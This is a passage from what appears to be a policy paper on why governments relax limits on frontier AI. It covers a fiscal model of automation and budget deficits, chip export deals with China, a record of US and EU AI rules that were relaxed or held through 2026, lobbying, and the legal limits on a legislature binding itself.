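Most of these estimates suggest that AI would help the American budget, if only a little. European governments may not get even that. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, built a model of countries that tax wages more heavily than income from capital and pay for services such as health care and education out of taxes. They start from an equation for the primary deficit, which leaves out interest on existing debt:

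b = s_E − τ_L s_L − τ_K(1 − s_L) − τ_c(1 − s_E) − τ̃

Here b is the deficit as a share of value added, a measure of the economy's total output. Public services take up a share s_E of value added, and workers receive a share s_L as pay. The government taxes labour income at the rate τ_L, capital income at τ_K and private consumption at τ_c. The last term, τ̃, is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending, and the model holds it constant as a share of value added. If tax rates stay the same, the deficit changes by

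Δb = (1 + τ_c)Δs_E − (τ_L − τ_K)Δs_L.

The second part of this expression is the tax-base channel. Across the EU's 27 countries, the average tax rate in 2023 was 37.0 per cent on labour income and 19.6 per cent on capital income. At these rates, when automation moves one percentage point of national income from workers to the owners of machines and software, the government loses revenue equal to about 0.17 per cent of national income.

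The first part of the fiscal pressure comes through public services. In the model, automation raises wages throughout the economy. Schools and hospitals rely more on labour than other producers do, so their costs rise relative to everything else, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. If people still want roughly the same amount of teaching and care relative to their other consumption, public services take up a larger share of the economy.

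In the benchmark scenario, capital takes over another 5 percentage points of private-sector tasks and 2.5 points of public-service tasks, at first saving 20 per cent of the cost of each. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, which adds 0.79 points to the deficit through the tax base. The higher cost of public services adds only 0.09. In total, the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added (the components don't sum exactly because of rounding), while output grows by 12 per cent. Tax receipts rise more slowly than output because wages grow by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent.

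This result assumes that the government expands public services as people become richer, by about 11 per cent in the benchmark. If it keeps providing the same number of school places and hospital treatments, the deficit falls by 1.54 points instead. Voters would then see their private consumption grow by 17 per cent while public services stayed the same. The deficit would not change if services grew by 7.3 per cent.

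Bastani and colleagues also varied the benchmark. The figures below are changes in the deficit in percentage points of value added.

| Variation on the EU-27 benchmark | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Public services automate as fast as the private sector | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| The total stock of capital cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and do not pay the country's capital tax | +2.9 | +2.9 |
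| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay the country's capital tax | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Faster automation of public services makes them cheaper, but it also moves more income to lightly taxed capital and makes the economy larger, which increases demand for services. The effect on the deficit differs between countries mainly because their tax systems differ. In the benchmark with growing services, the deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital is small, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap is the widest in the EU.

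The fourth row of the table should worry a European government that is thinking of relaxing a limit so that American companies can sell their models. If those companies own the systems that replace European workers, much of the new income leaves the country, along with the tax revenue from spending it. The deficit then rises even if the government refuses to expand services.

The headline result depends heavily on Bastani and colleagues' assumption that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. Many governments instead raise benefits in line with prices or wages, which grow more slowly in the model. Spending on benefits would then fall by 2.0 points of value added under price indexation, or by 1.5 under wage indexation. Either fall would more than offset the benchmark's 0.87-point rise. But the model also assumes full employment. If AI put many people out of work, the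 government would collect less tax and pay more benefits.

So even the direction of the effect on European budgets is uncertain, and Bastani and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. They do not study deployment limits or whether governments relax them. But their model suggests that a government could lift a limit to help its budget, get the growth it hoped for and still have the deficit. To reduce it, the government might have to tax capital more heavily, charge for public services or let them shrink relative to the economy. Ministers who count on AI to repair the budget probably hope to avoid these choices.

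### What governments expect and what a limit would cost

Some people in government do count on AI to relieve fiscal pressure. The Irish Times column describes a White House economic team that relies on deregulation and AI-driven productivity to bring down the debt. The Trump administration forecasts growth of about 3 per cent, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), a post from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI). CBO expects 1.8 per cent. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) calls it wishful thinking to bet on AI to fix the budget.

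Congress has shown less interest. The House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned CBO's first report on the subject, but the report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, concluded that even the direction of the effects on revenue and spending was uncertain. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compared scenarios ranging from broad productivity gains to permanent job losses. Douglas Elmendorf, who led CBO from 2009 to 2015, said in an interview carried by Columbia Gorge News that he saw no sign that Congress was grappling with how AI would affect the budget. If he is right, legislators who vote to relax AI limits are probably not doing so because of budget forecasts. The administration's optimism is better documented, but it concerns growth in general, which a government may want for many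 reasons besides revenue.

The third premise, that a limit delays the improvement, is only partly true. CBO attributes the improvement to wider adoption of generative AI, and much of that adoption could involve systems already on sale. A limit on new frontier models would leave those systems available.

Even a limit on all AI would cost the American government little in the short run if CBO is right. A gain of 1 per cent over ten years is roughly 0.1 per cent a year. In an economy that produces about $32 trillion a year, a one-year delay would therefore reduce annual output by about $32 billion and federal revenue by about $5.6 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the 2026 deficit. Under Yale's boom scenario, the delay would cost more: $54 billion in 2030, if the extra $216 billion built up evenly over four years. Few finance ministers would ignore that amount, even though it is only 2.5 per cent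 of that year's deficit.

Fiscal pressure also makes it matter when money arrives or is saved, which weakens the link between the fourth premise and the forecasts. A treasury that must close this year's budget gap, perhaps under a fiscal rule such as a debt brake, gets no help from higher output in 2036. It can save money at once by not setting up a regulator or by postponing a law that public agencies would have to pay to follow. Colorado delayed its AI law during a session called to address a budget shortfall, though the timing alone does not prove that money was the reason. Payments from AI and chip companies can also arrive quickly.

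### Chip sales to China

The clearest case of a government naming a price for relaxing a limit on AI involves export controls on chips. These are not deployment limits as defined here, because they restrict AI hardware, but the government faces a similar temptation to relax them. In April 2025 the United States barred Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. He told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated the figure down.

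Trump's account shows that money was part of the bargain, but not that it caused the change of policy, since Nvidia had announced the licences a month earlier. By then officials had offered other reasons, including trade negotiations with China and the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, this time for a 25 per cent share of the revenue.

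The legal basis for the August arrangement was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods for that reason. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government to charge for processing a licence application. The government could reply that the companies had agreed to pay and that a voluntary payment is not a tax. Nvidia was the obvious party to challenge the arrangement in court, but it had little reason to because it wanted the sales, like the developer in the earlier example that would waive its claim.

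The administration found a safer method for the H200. In January 2026 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. H200s come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing before going to China, so the government could collect its share as a tax on imports.

The early receipts were tiny. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not yet published a rule requiring the 15 per cent payment. Its H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million, 15 per cent of which is $7.5 million. In February 2026 Nvidia had still reported no revenue from selling H200s to China, partly because it did not know whether the Chinese government would allow them in. For a government with a $1.9 trillion deficit, the precedent matters more than the money, because once it has sold one exception, other companies can reasonably ask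 to buy their own.

### Shares, tax exemptions and broadband grants

Governments can also profit from AI companies as shareholders. In August 2025 the United States agreed to buy about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. A government that owns shares in a company loses money when a limit reduces the company's profits, and the same government may be responsible for deciding whether to keep the limit.

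This incentive is easy to exaggerate. The US corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so the federal government already had a larger claim on American companies' profits than a 10 per cent shareholding provides. A shareholding also gives the government an asset whose price everyone can see fall on the day it announces a new rule. For now this is only an opportunity for influence, because nobody has shown that the Intel stake led the government to relax an AI limit. In addition, Intel makes chips, not frontier models, so a deployment limit would affect it only indirectly.

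Data centres give state and local governments a similar interest. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's legislative auditors calculated in 2024 that the state's exemption had cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. An exemption reduces revenue at first, contrary to the first premise, but governments accept the loss because they hope for construction jobs and local property taxes. Some Virginian counties now depend on those taxes, which gives them good reason to oppose anything that would leave their data centres idle. But counties do not decide which models a company may release, so they can influence those decisions only by persuading a state or national government.

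The federal government has also deliberately tried to put fiscal pressure on states. In 2021 Congress provided $42.45 billion to extend broadband internet access, mostly through grants to the states. In mid-2025 Republican senators proposed an extra $500 million that states could receive only if they refrained from regulating AI, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold part of the 2021 money, as far as the law allowed, from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. The order covered funds left over after states had paid to build networks, which officials put at about $21 billion.

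The order ties the money to state AI laws in writing, so the federal government's intention is documented. If a legislature weakened its AI law and cited the broadband money, that would be good evidence that the order had affected the state, but weakening the law after lobbying from local companies would prove little. States could also challenge the condition in court. The Supreme Court lets the federal government attach conditions to grants, but they must be clear when the states accept the money and related to the purpose of the grant. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband programme.

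### The soft budget constraint

A government that has put money into an industry may find it hard to let the industry fail. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for a related problem in socialist economies, where state-owned firms overspent because they expected the state to rescue them. In his account, a rescue could take the form of subsidies, tax relief or easy credit.

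Dewatripont and Maskin explained in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) why a funder may rescue a bad project even though it would have refused to start one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives a loan of 1 and then turns out to need another 1 before it can repay 1.5. The funder loses 0.5 overall, so it would not have lent if it had known. But once the first loan is spent, stopping brings in nothing and lending another 1 brings in 1.5, so the funder lends again. Managers who foresee this have little reason to avoid bad projects. The funder is in the same position as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

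In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, spreading finance among many lenders can solve this problem. If the first lender has no money left, the manager must get the second loan from another lender. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the project carefully, because it must share the proceeds. Poorer supervision reduces what the project earns. If a second loan of 1 would bring in only 0.9, nobody offers it. Managers expect this, so they don't propose bad projects.

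The theory fits frontier AI only partly. Kornai's firms belonged to the state, whereas private investors and large technology companies pay for most AI development. According to Bove, large American technology companies had by February committed around $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, far more than the $8.9 billion for Intel. Because the money comes from many sources, a company that overspends cannot be sure that anyone will rescue it. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for borrowing to build AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark after criticism, and the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

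But a government may depend on AI investment without having paid for any of it. CBO expects business investment to grow by 3.9 per cent in 2026, largely because of data centres and their equipment. If a major developer ran out of money while one of its models was waiting for approval, the government would have to consider the effect on jobs, share prices and tax receipts. It could help by letting the company release the model early. Such a waiver would be a rescue in Kornai's sense, and a government short of money might well prefer it to a loan because it needs no public spending. Developers that expect this treatment have less reason to keep enough cash to survive a long safety review.

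## Political pressure and the record of AI limits so far

A government that has promised to limit AI faces political as well as financial pressure. Elections bring in new leaders, companies lobby, and ministers fear that a rival country will get ahead. American and European governments have adopted enough AI limits since 2023 to give some idea of how these pressures work. Most of the limits require companies to test, document or report on their systems, and few directly restrict the deployment of frontier AI. Two of the best-known laws, in Colorado and the EU, mainly concern everyday uses such as screening job applicants.

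The table covers prominent examples up to early December 2026. "Months" means the time from adopting a limit to relaxing it, or from proposing it to withdrawing it.

| Limit | Adopted, and how | What changed, and when | Months | Reason officials gave | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order on AI | October 2023, executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 | It threatened American technological leadership | Republicans and technology investors |
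| Duty to report on work on powerful models | September 2024, proposed regulation | The Trump administration withdrew it in December 2025 | 15 | None reported | OpenAI and AI investors had objected |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024, statute | The legislature postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026 | 15, then 24 | It went too far | AI companies and the governor |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2024, statute | An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months | 24 | Technical standards were not ready, and Europe had to compete | Some member states and the Trump administration |
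| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2024, statute | No delay; the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 | – | – | – |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025, statute | No relaxation | – | – | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, statute | Amendments lowered the fines and removed a ban on deploying dangerous models | 0 (agreed at signing) | Consistency with California | The governor and technology companies |
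| Early government access to frontier models | May 2026, draft executive order | Trump called off the signing that day, then signed a weaker version in June | 0 | The American lead over China | Reportedly David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg; Musk and Meta deny it |
| Export controls on new Anthropic models | June 2026, executive decision | The administration partly lifted them the same month | Under 1 | None reported | Industry wanted a formal process |
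| Illinois' SB 315 | By October 2026, statute | No relaxation | – | – | – |
| White House Accord | September 2026, voluntary agreement | No relaxation; signatories agreed deadlines in December | – | – | – |

### A change of president

Biden's executive order imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the Republican Party had promised in its platform six months earlier. The revocation is a clear example of a type shift, a change in the government's aims.

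The revocation left an unfinished regulation without support. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report regularly on their work, including their safety tests. The proposal stayed on the official agenda for most of 2025 before the Trump administration withdrew it.

One part of Biden's policy survived, the testing of models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the federal centre that began this testing under Biden still does it through voluntary agreements with the major developers. The centre looks for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The testing may have lasted because it forbids nothing, and because a government that dislikes regulation still wants to know what the models can do.

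### Washington turns towards oversight

In spring 2026 the Trump administration began to want limits of its own. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, gives three reasons. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, had alarmed national security officials. Other countries had begun to write their own rules. And David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had urged Trump to leave the industry alone, had lost his post as the White House's AI adviser in March.

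The White House drafted an order that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Some of the officials and others who spoke to the press said the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't attend (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

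Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* collects the reports of lobbying. Politico reported that Sacks called Trump that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called and that the calls changed Trump's mind. Musk said this was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump only afterwards. The reports of lobbying are compatible with Trump's own explanation, since Sacks could have persuaded him by talking about China, but only Trump's explanation is on the record.

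Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. The access period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Companies had reportedly asked for 14. Neither version required anyone to wait, because both were voluntary and ruled out a licensing requirement. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gives no one the right to enforce the order against the government in court.

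Within weeks the administration went much further than either draft. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, which stopped the company from releasing them. It then pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. On 26 June it announced that it would lift some of the controls on Anthropic, but it kept Fable 5 blocked without saying why. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the result as an "almost complete moratorium on new releases".

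Khan has an obvious reason to prefer Biden's policy, but some of its former opponents agreed with him. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico the improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. They couldn't prepare for a test whose criteria nobody had published. The controls were probably the strictest limits on frontier deployment that any American government had imposed, but they didn't bind the government, because officials could block or release a model overnight. The executives' complaint suggests that developers might support a binding rule if the alternative is unpredictable, which could make them useful allies for a government trying to bind itself.

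### Colorado and the EU relax laws before they apply

Colorado's AI Act required companies that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They also had to assess their systems every year and report problems to the state's attorney general. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025, at a special session the governor had called over the budget, legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026. Less than seven weeks before the new date, they replaced the law.

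The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It drops the duty of care, the annual assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must instead tell people when AI plays a material part in a decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and let them correct errors and ask for human review.

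The state may not be able to enforce even this in January. Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general and xAI then jointly requested a pause in enforcement, which the court granted for the replacement law as well. The pause lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and the attorney general can't pursue any violation that occurs before then. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file that request, so it could wait until 29 January if the state finishes the rules on the last permitted day.

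Colorado's commitment to its 2024 AI act was doubtful from the start. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the act only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it. A company that heard his doubts in May 2024 had good reason to put off preparing for the law. By 2025 Polis supported a federal ban on most state AI laws, as Kraus points out. The legislature deadlocked repeatedly before it adopted a plan from a working group that Polis had convened.

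Opinions differ on how much Colorado gave up. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) says the state has moved to a more targeted law rather than abandoning regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the new law lacks many of the old safety and testing requirements. Both descriptions are accurate. The change most clearly hurts companies that prepared for the first law. That law had offered a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and corrected the violations they found, and Jones Walker warns that the new law no longer rewards that work. Companies that waited avoided the expense of preparing, which will make Colorado's next deadline less credible.

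The EU's Digital Omnibus amendment postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* traces the change to two reports on Europe's competitiveness by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. European leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Council took only weeks to agree its position in March 2026. Sweden's prime minister had already asked for a pause, and the Trump administration had lobbied against implementing the act.

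The main practical argument for delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply did not exist yet. This was a fair objection, because a company can't meet a requirement that nobody has specified. But European public bodies had set the timetable and shared responsibility for getting the standards written, so their own lateness became a reason for delay, much as the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain became a reason to build dams. The same package added the bans on AI-generated intimate images, so EU lawmakers were still willing to prohibit narrow and obvious harms.

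### Laws that held or tightened

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. California has since added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In Europe, the Omnibus did not delay the Commission's new power to fine the makers of general-purpose models.

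New York's RAISE Act originally included a limit on deployment. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act applies from 1 January 2027, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker.

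All the surviving statutes make companies disclose information, report incidents or accept audits. None stops a company from releasing a finished model merely because the model is dangerous. These statutes may have lasted because they place little burden on companies, in which case their survival is weak evidence of how a stricter law would fare.

The federal government can also undo a state's law. The executive order of December 2025 that threatened states' broadband money also told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the agency has no power to override state laws.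 Congress has much clearer legal authority to do so. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a proposed three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The elections of November 2026 made it less likely that Congress will broadly override state AI laws. Democrats won both houses, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The leading House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now proposes to let stronger state laws stand. Any bill setting new federal limits will also have to survive a veto by a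 president who favours light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

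Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

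The Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard notes. It mentions only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". All four layers restrain companies. The government did not promise to keep an unsafe model off the market, or to act if an auditor found one, so the Accord hardly counts as the government binding itself, even though the president signed it.

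The follow-up has mostly consisted of new committees. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

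The signatories agreed to the first deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. This improves on the original text because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since a company that misses the date has only failed to meet an aim and has not broken a promise.

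Earlier voluntary agreements faded without anyone formally ending them. In 2024 leading AI companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to protect elections from AI. Kraus notes that it expired at the end of that year and that the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. The White House Accord also carries a legal risk because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Companies that follow a standard set by statute would be much less exposed to such suits.

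### Lobbying and donations

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. Suppose a safety rule costs five developers $100 million each and gives 300 million people a benefit worth $5 each. The total benefit is three times the total cost, but each developer will readily hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend time defending a $5 benefit. Olson's theory is not about AI, but frontier AI fits it unusually well because so few companies bear the cost.

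France is a likely example. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying "could kill Mistral". Kraus plausibly connects these events, though the link rests on timing and personal ties. The EU adopted rules for general-purpose models anyway.

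Lobbyists also use the fiscal argument. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It also looks far too high beside the official forecast. If the 1 per cent gain in output that CBO expects from AI by 2036 builds up evenly, and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, all of AI's extra output would bring in roughly $330 billion in tax revenue by 2035. That is far less than the $561 billion CCIA expects from removing state laws alone.

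The industry often loses. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it. The year before, the US Senate had voted almost unanimously against a ban on state AI laws. Voters may also be less passive than Olson's theory implies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the poll combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a data centre's use of electricity may have no opinion on testing frontier models.

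The most serious allegation concerns donations to Trump's political group MAGA Inc. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* summarises an investigation by the news site The Lever that compares these donations with his decisions on AI. It lists $5 million given shortly before the inauguration by Tools for Humanity, a company of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave later, as did Musk, and Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in September 2025. Three months after that, the administration withdrew the proposed reporting rule. The article includes no response from the donors or the White House.

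These dates do not show that anyone bought a decision. The Republicans promised to revoke Biden's order half a year before the Tools for Humanity donation, and a rule written to carry out a revoked order had poor prospects with or without donations. Donors may have supported a president who already agreed with them. Donating also did not protect the donors for long, since the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 nine months after the Brockmans' gift. Donations may still have won access or encouraged officials to do what they already intended, but neither effect would leave much evidence.

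### The argument from competition with China

Lobbyists and politicians argue that limits will let China win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to lead in AI. According to the paper, this belief assumes that a lead gained this way will last, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

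Abiri rejects all three. He answers the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A supporter of deregulation could reply that even a short delay might lose so small a lead, so the figure is better evidence against hopes of permanent dominance than against worries about delay. Abiri answers the second by arguing that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, which fits the executives' complaints of June 2026. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and it may not carry over to a field where a few months matter so much.

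His strongest reply, to the third assumption, is that rivals and criminals soon acquire similar abilities, so a country that drops its safeguards also becomes easier to attack. How much this counts against relaxing a particular limit depends on whether that limit would have prevented anything.

Trump's decisions suggest that fear of China was not the only consideration. He cited it as his reason for postponing a voluntary review in May 2026, five months after agreeing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other, given the officials' argument about keeping China dependent on American chips. But a government concerned mainly about Chinese AI would probably have worried more about the chip sales.

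National security fears can weaken support for AI limits as well as strengthen it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, an influential Trump donor compared it to Sputnik, and politicians talked of removing obstacles. After Mythos's hacking abilities became apparent in 2026, the same administration began blocking releases. A limit that depends on security fears for support may therefore last only until another alarming event turns those fears against it.

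### The delay between adoption and application

Colorado gave companies 21 months to prepare for its AI Act, and the EU gave them two years for most of its duties on high-risk AI systems. Both governments relaxed these requirements before they took effect. California gave companies three months to prepare for SB 53, which is still intact.

A long delay before a law takes effect weakens it. Companies can foresee the cost of complying before anyone has benefited from the law's protection, so opponents are better organised than supporters. The start date also gives lobbyists a deadline to work towards. Once the law applies, companies that have paid to comply lose less by keeping it, and some will resent a change that rewards competitors who did nothing. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested can therefore protect a limit if it comes before a repeal, but leave the limit exposed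 if it comes before the limit takes effect.

Some laws need a long delay before they take effect. California could move quickly because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report things they already know. The EU's high-risk duties need technical standards, auditors and trained officials, which take a long time to prepare, and such demands also attract opposition. A long delay may therefore partly reflect how difficult a law is to carry out. The duties for general-purpose models are a counterexample, since the EU phased them in over two years and did not postpone them.

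### Which instruments last

Executive decisions in the table seem to last weeks or months, and statutes longer. For example, Trump removed Biden's order alone and in a day, while Colorado's legislators needed two years and several failed attempts to replace their act.

But the cases are few, recent and not independent. Every federal relaxation came under one president, so counting them separately overstates the evidence about executive orders in general. The selection also favours laws that made news, and a government's quiet decision to stop enforcing a limit rarely makes news. Finally, the type of instrument correlates with what it demands. The statutes that held mostly require transparency, and the one American bill in the table that would have banned dangerous deployments lost that ban before the governor signed it.

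No government in the table has relaxed a statute after it began to apply, but this is weak evidence that the limits will last. Only two sets of duties, California's and the EU's for general-purpose models, have clearly applied for most of a year or longer. Even if each had a 30 per cent chance of being relaxed in its first year, and the two were independent, both would survive that year 49 per cent of the time.

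## Contracts with the state and the legal limits on self-binding

The next legislature can repeal a statute, so a government that wants a firmer commitment might sign a contract, which gives the other party a legal claim if the government changes course. Courts in the United States and England have spent two centuries deciding how far such claims go. The leading cases before 2026 were about savings banks, lotteries and silk rather than AI, so their lessons for deployment limits are inferences.

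### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

In Fletcher v. Peck (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall stated the general American rule that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of its successor. Otherwise, representatives elected in 2028 could have less authority than those elected in 2026 merely because they were elected later. Lawyers use the term "entrenchment" for an attempt to make a law hard or impossible to repeal.

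Britain tried a mild form of self-binding in 2011, when Parliament passed a law that generally required two-thirds of all MPs to approve an early election. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government repeatedly failed to get two-thirds. It then introduced a short bill that named an election date and needed only an ordinary majority, and Parliament passed it. Parliament could get around an AI act that required a two-thirds vote to relax a deployment limit in the same way.

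The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that the rule against entrenchment makes little sense. Legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, selling land or starting wars, so they could reasonably do it by statute too. The usual answer is that a later legislature can respond to a debt by raising taxes or cutting spending, but an unrepealable law leaves it no response. That answer is fairly persuasive for AI, where a rule written today may look foolish in three years.

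The rule has exceptions. A constitution can restrict every later legislature, and so can membership of a larger legal order. For example, no national parliament in the EU can repeal the AI Act by itself. English courts also treat a few statutes as "constitutional" and consider them repealed only if Parliament says so expressly. Parliament could still relax an AI limit in such a statute, but it would have to do so expressly.

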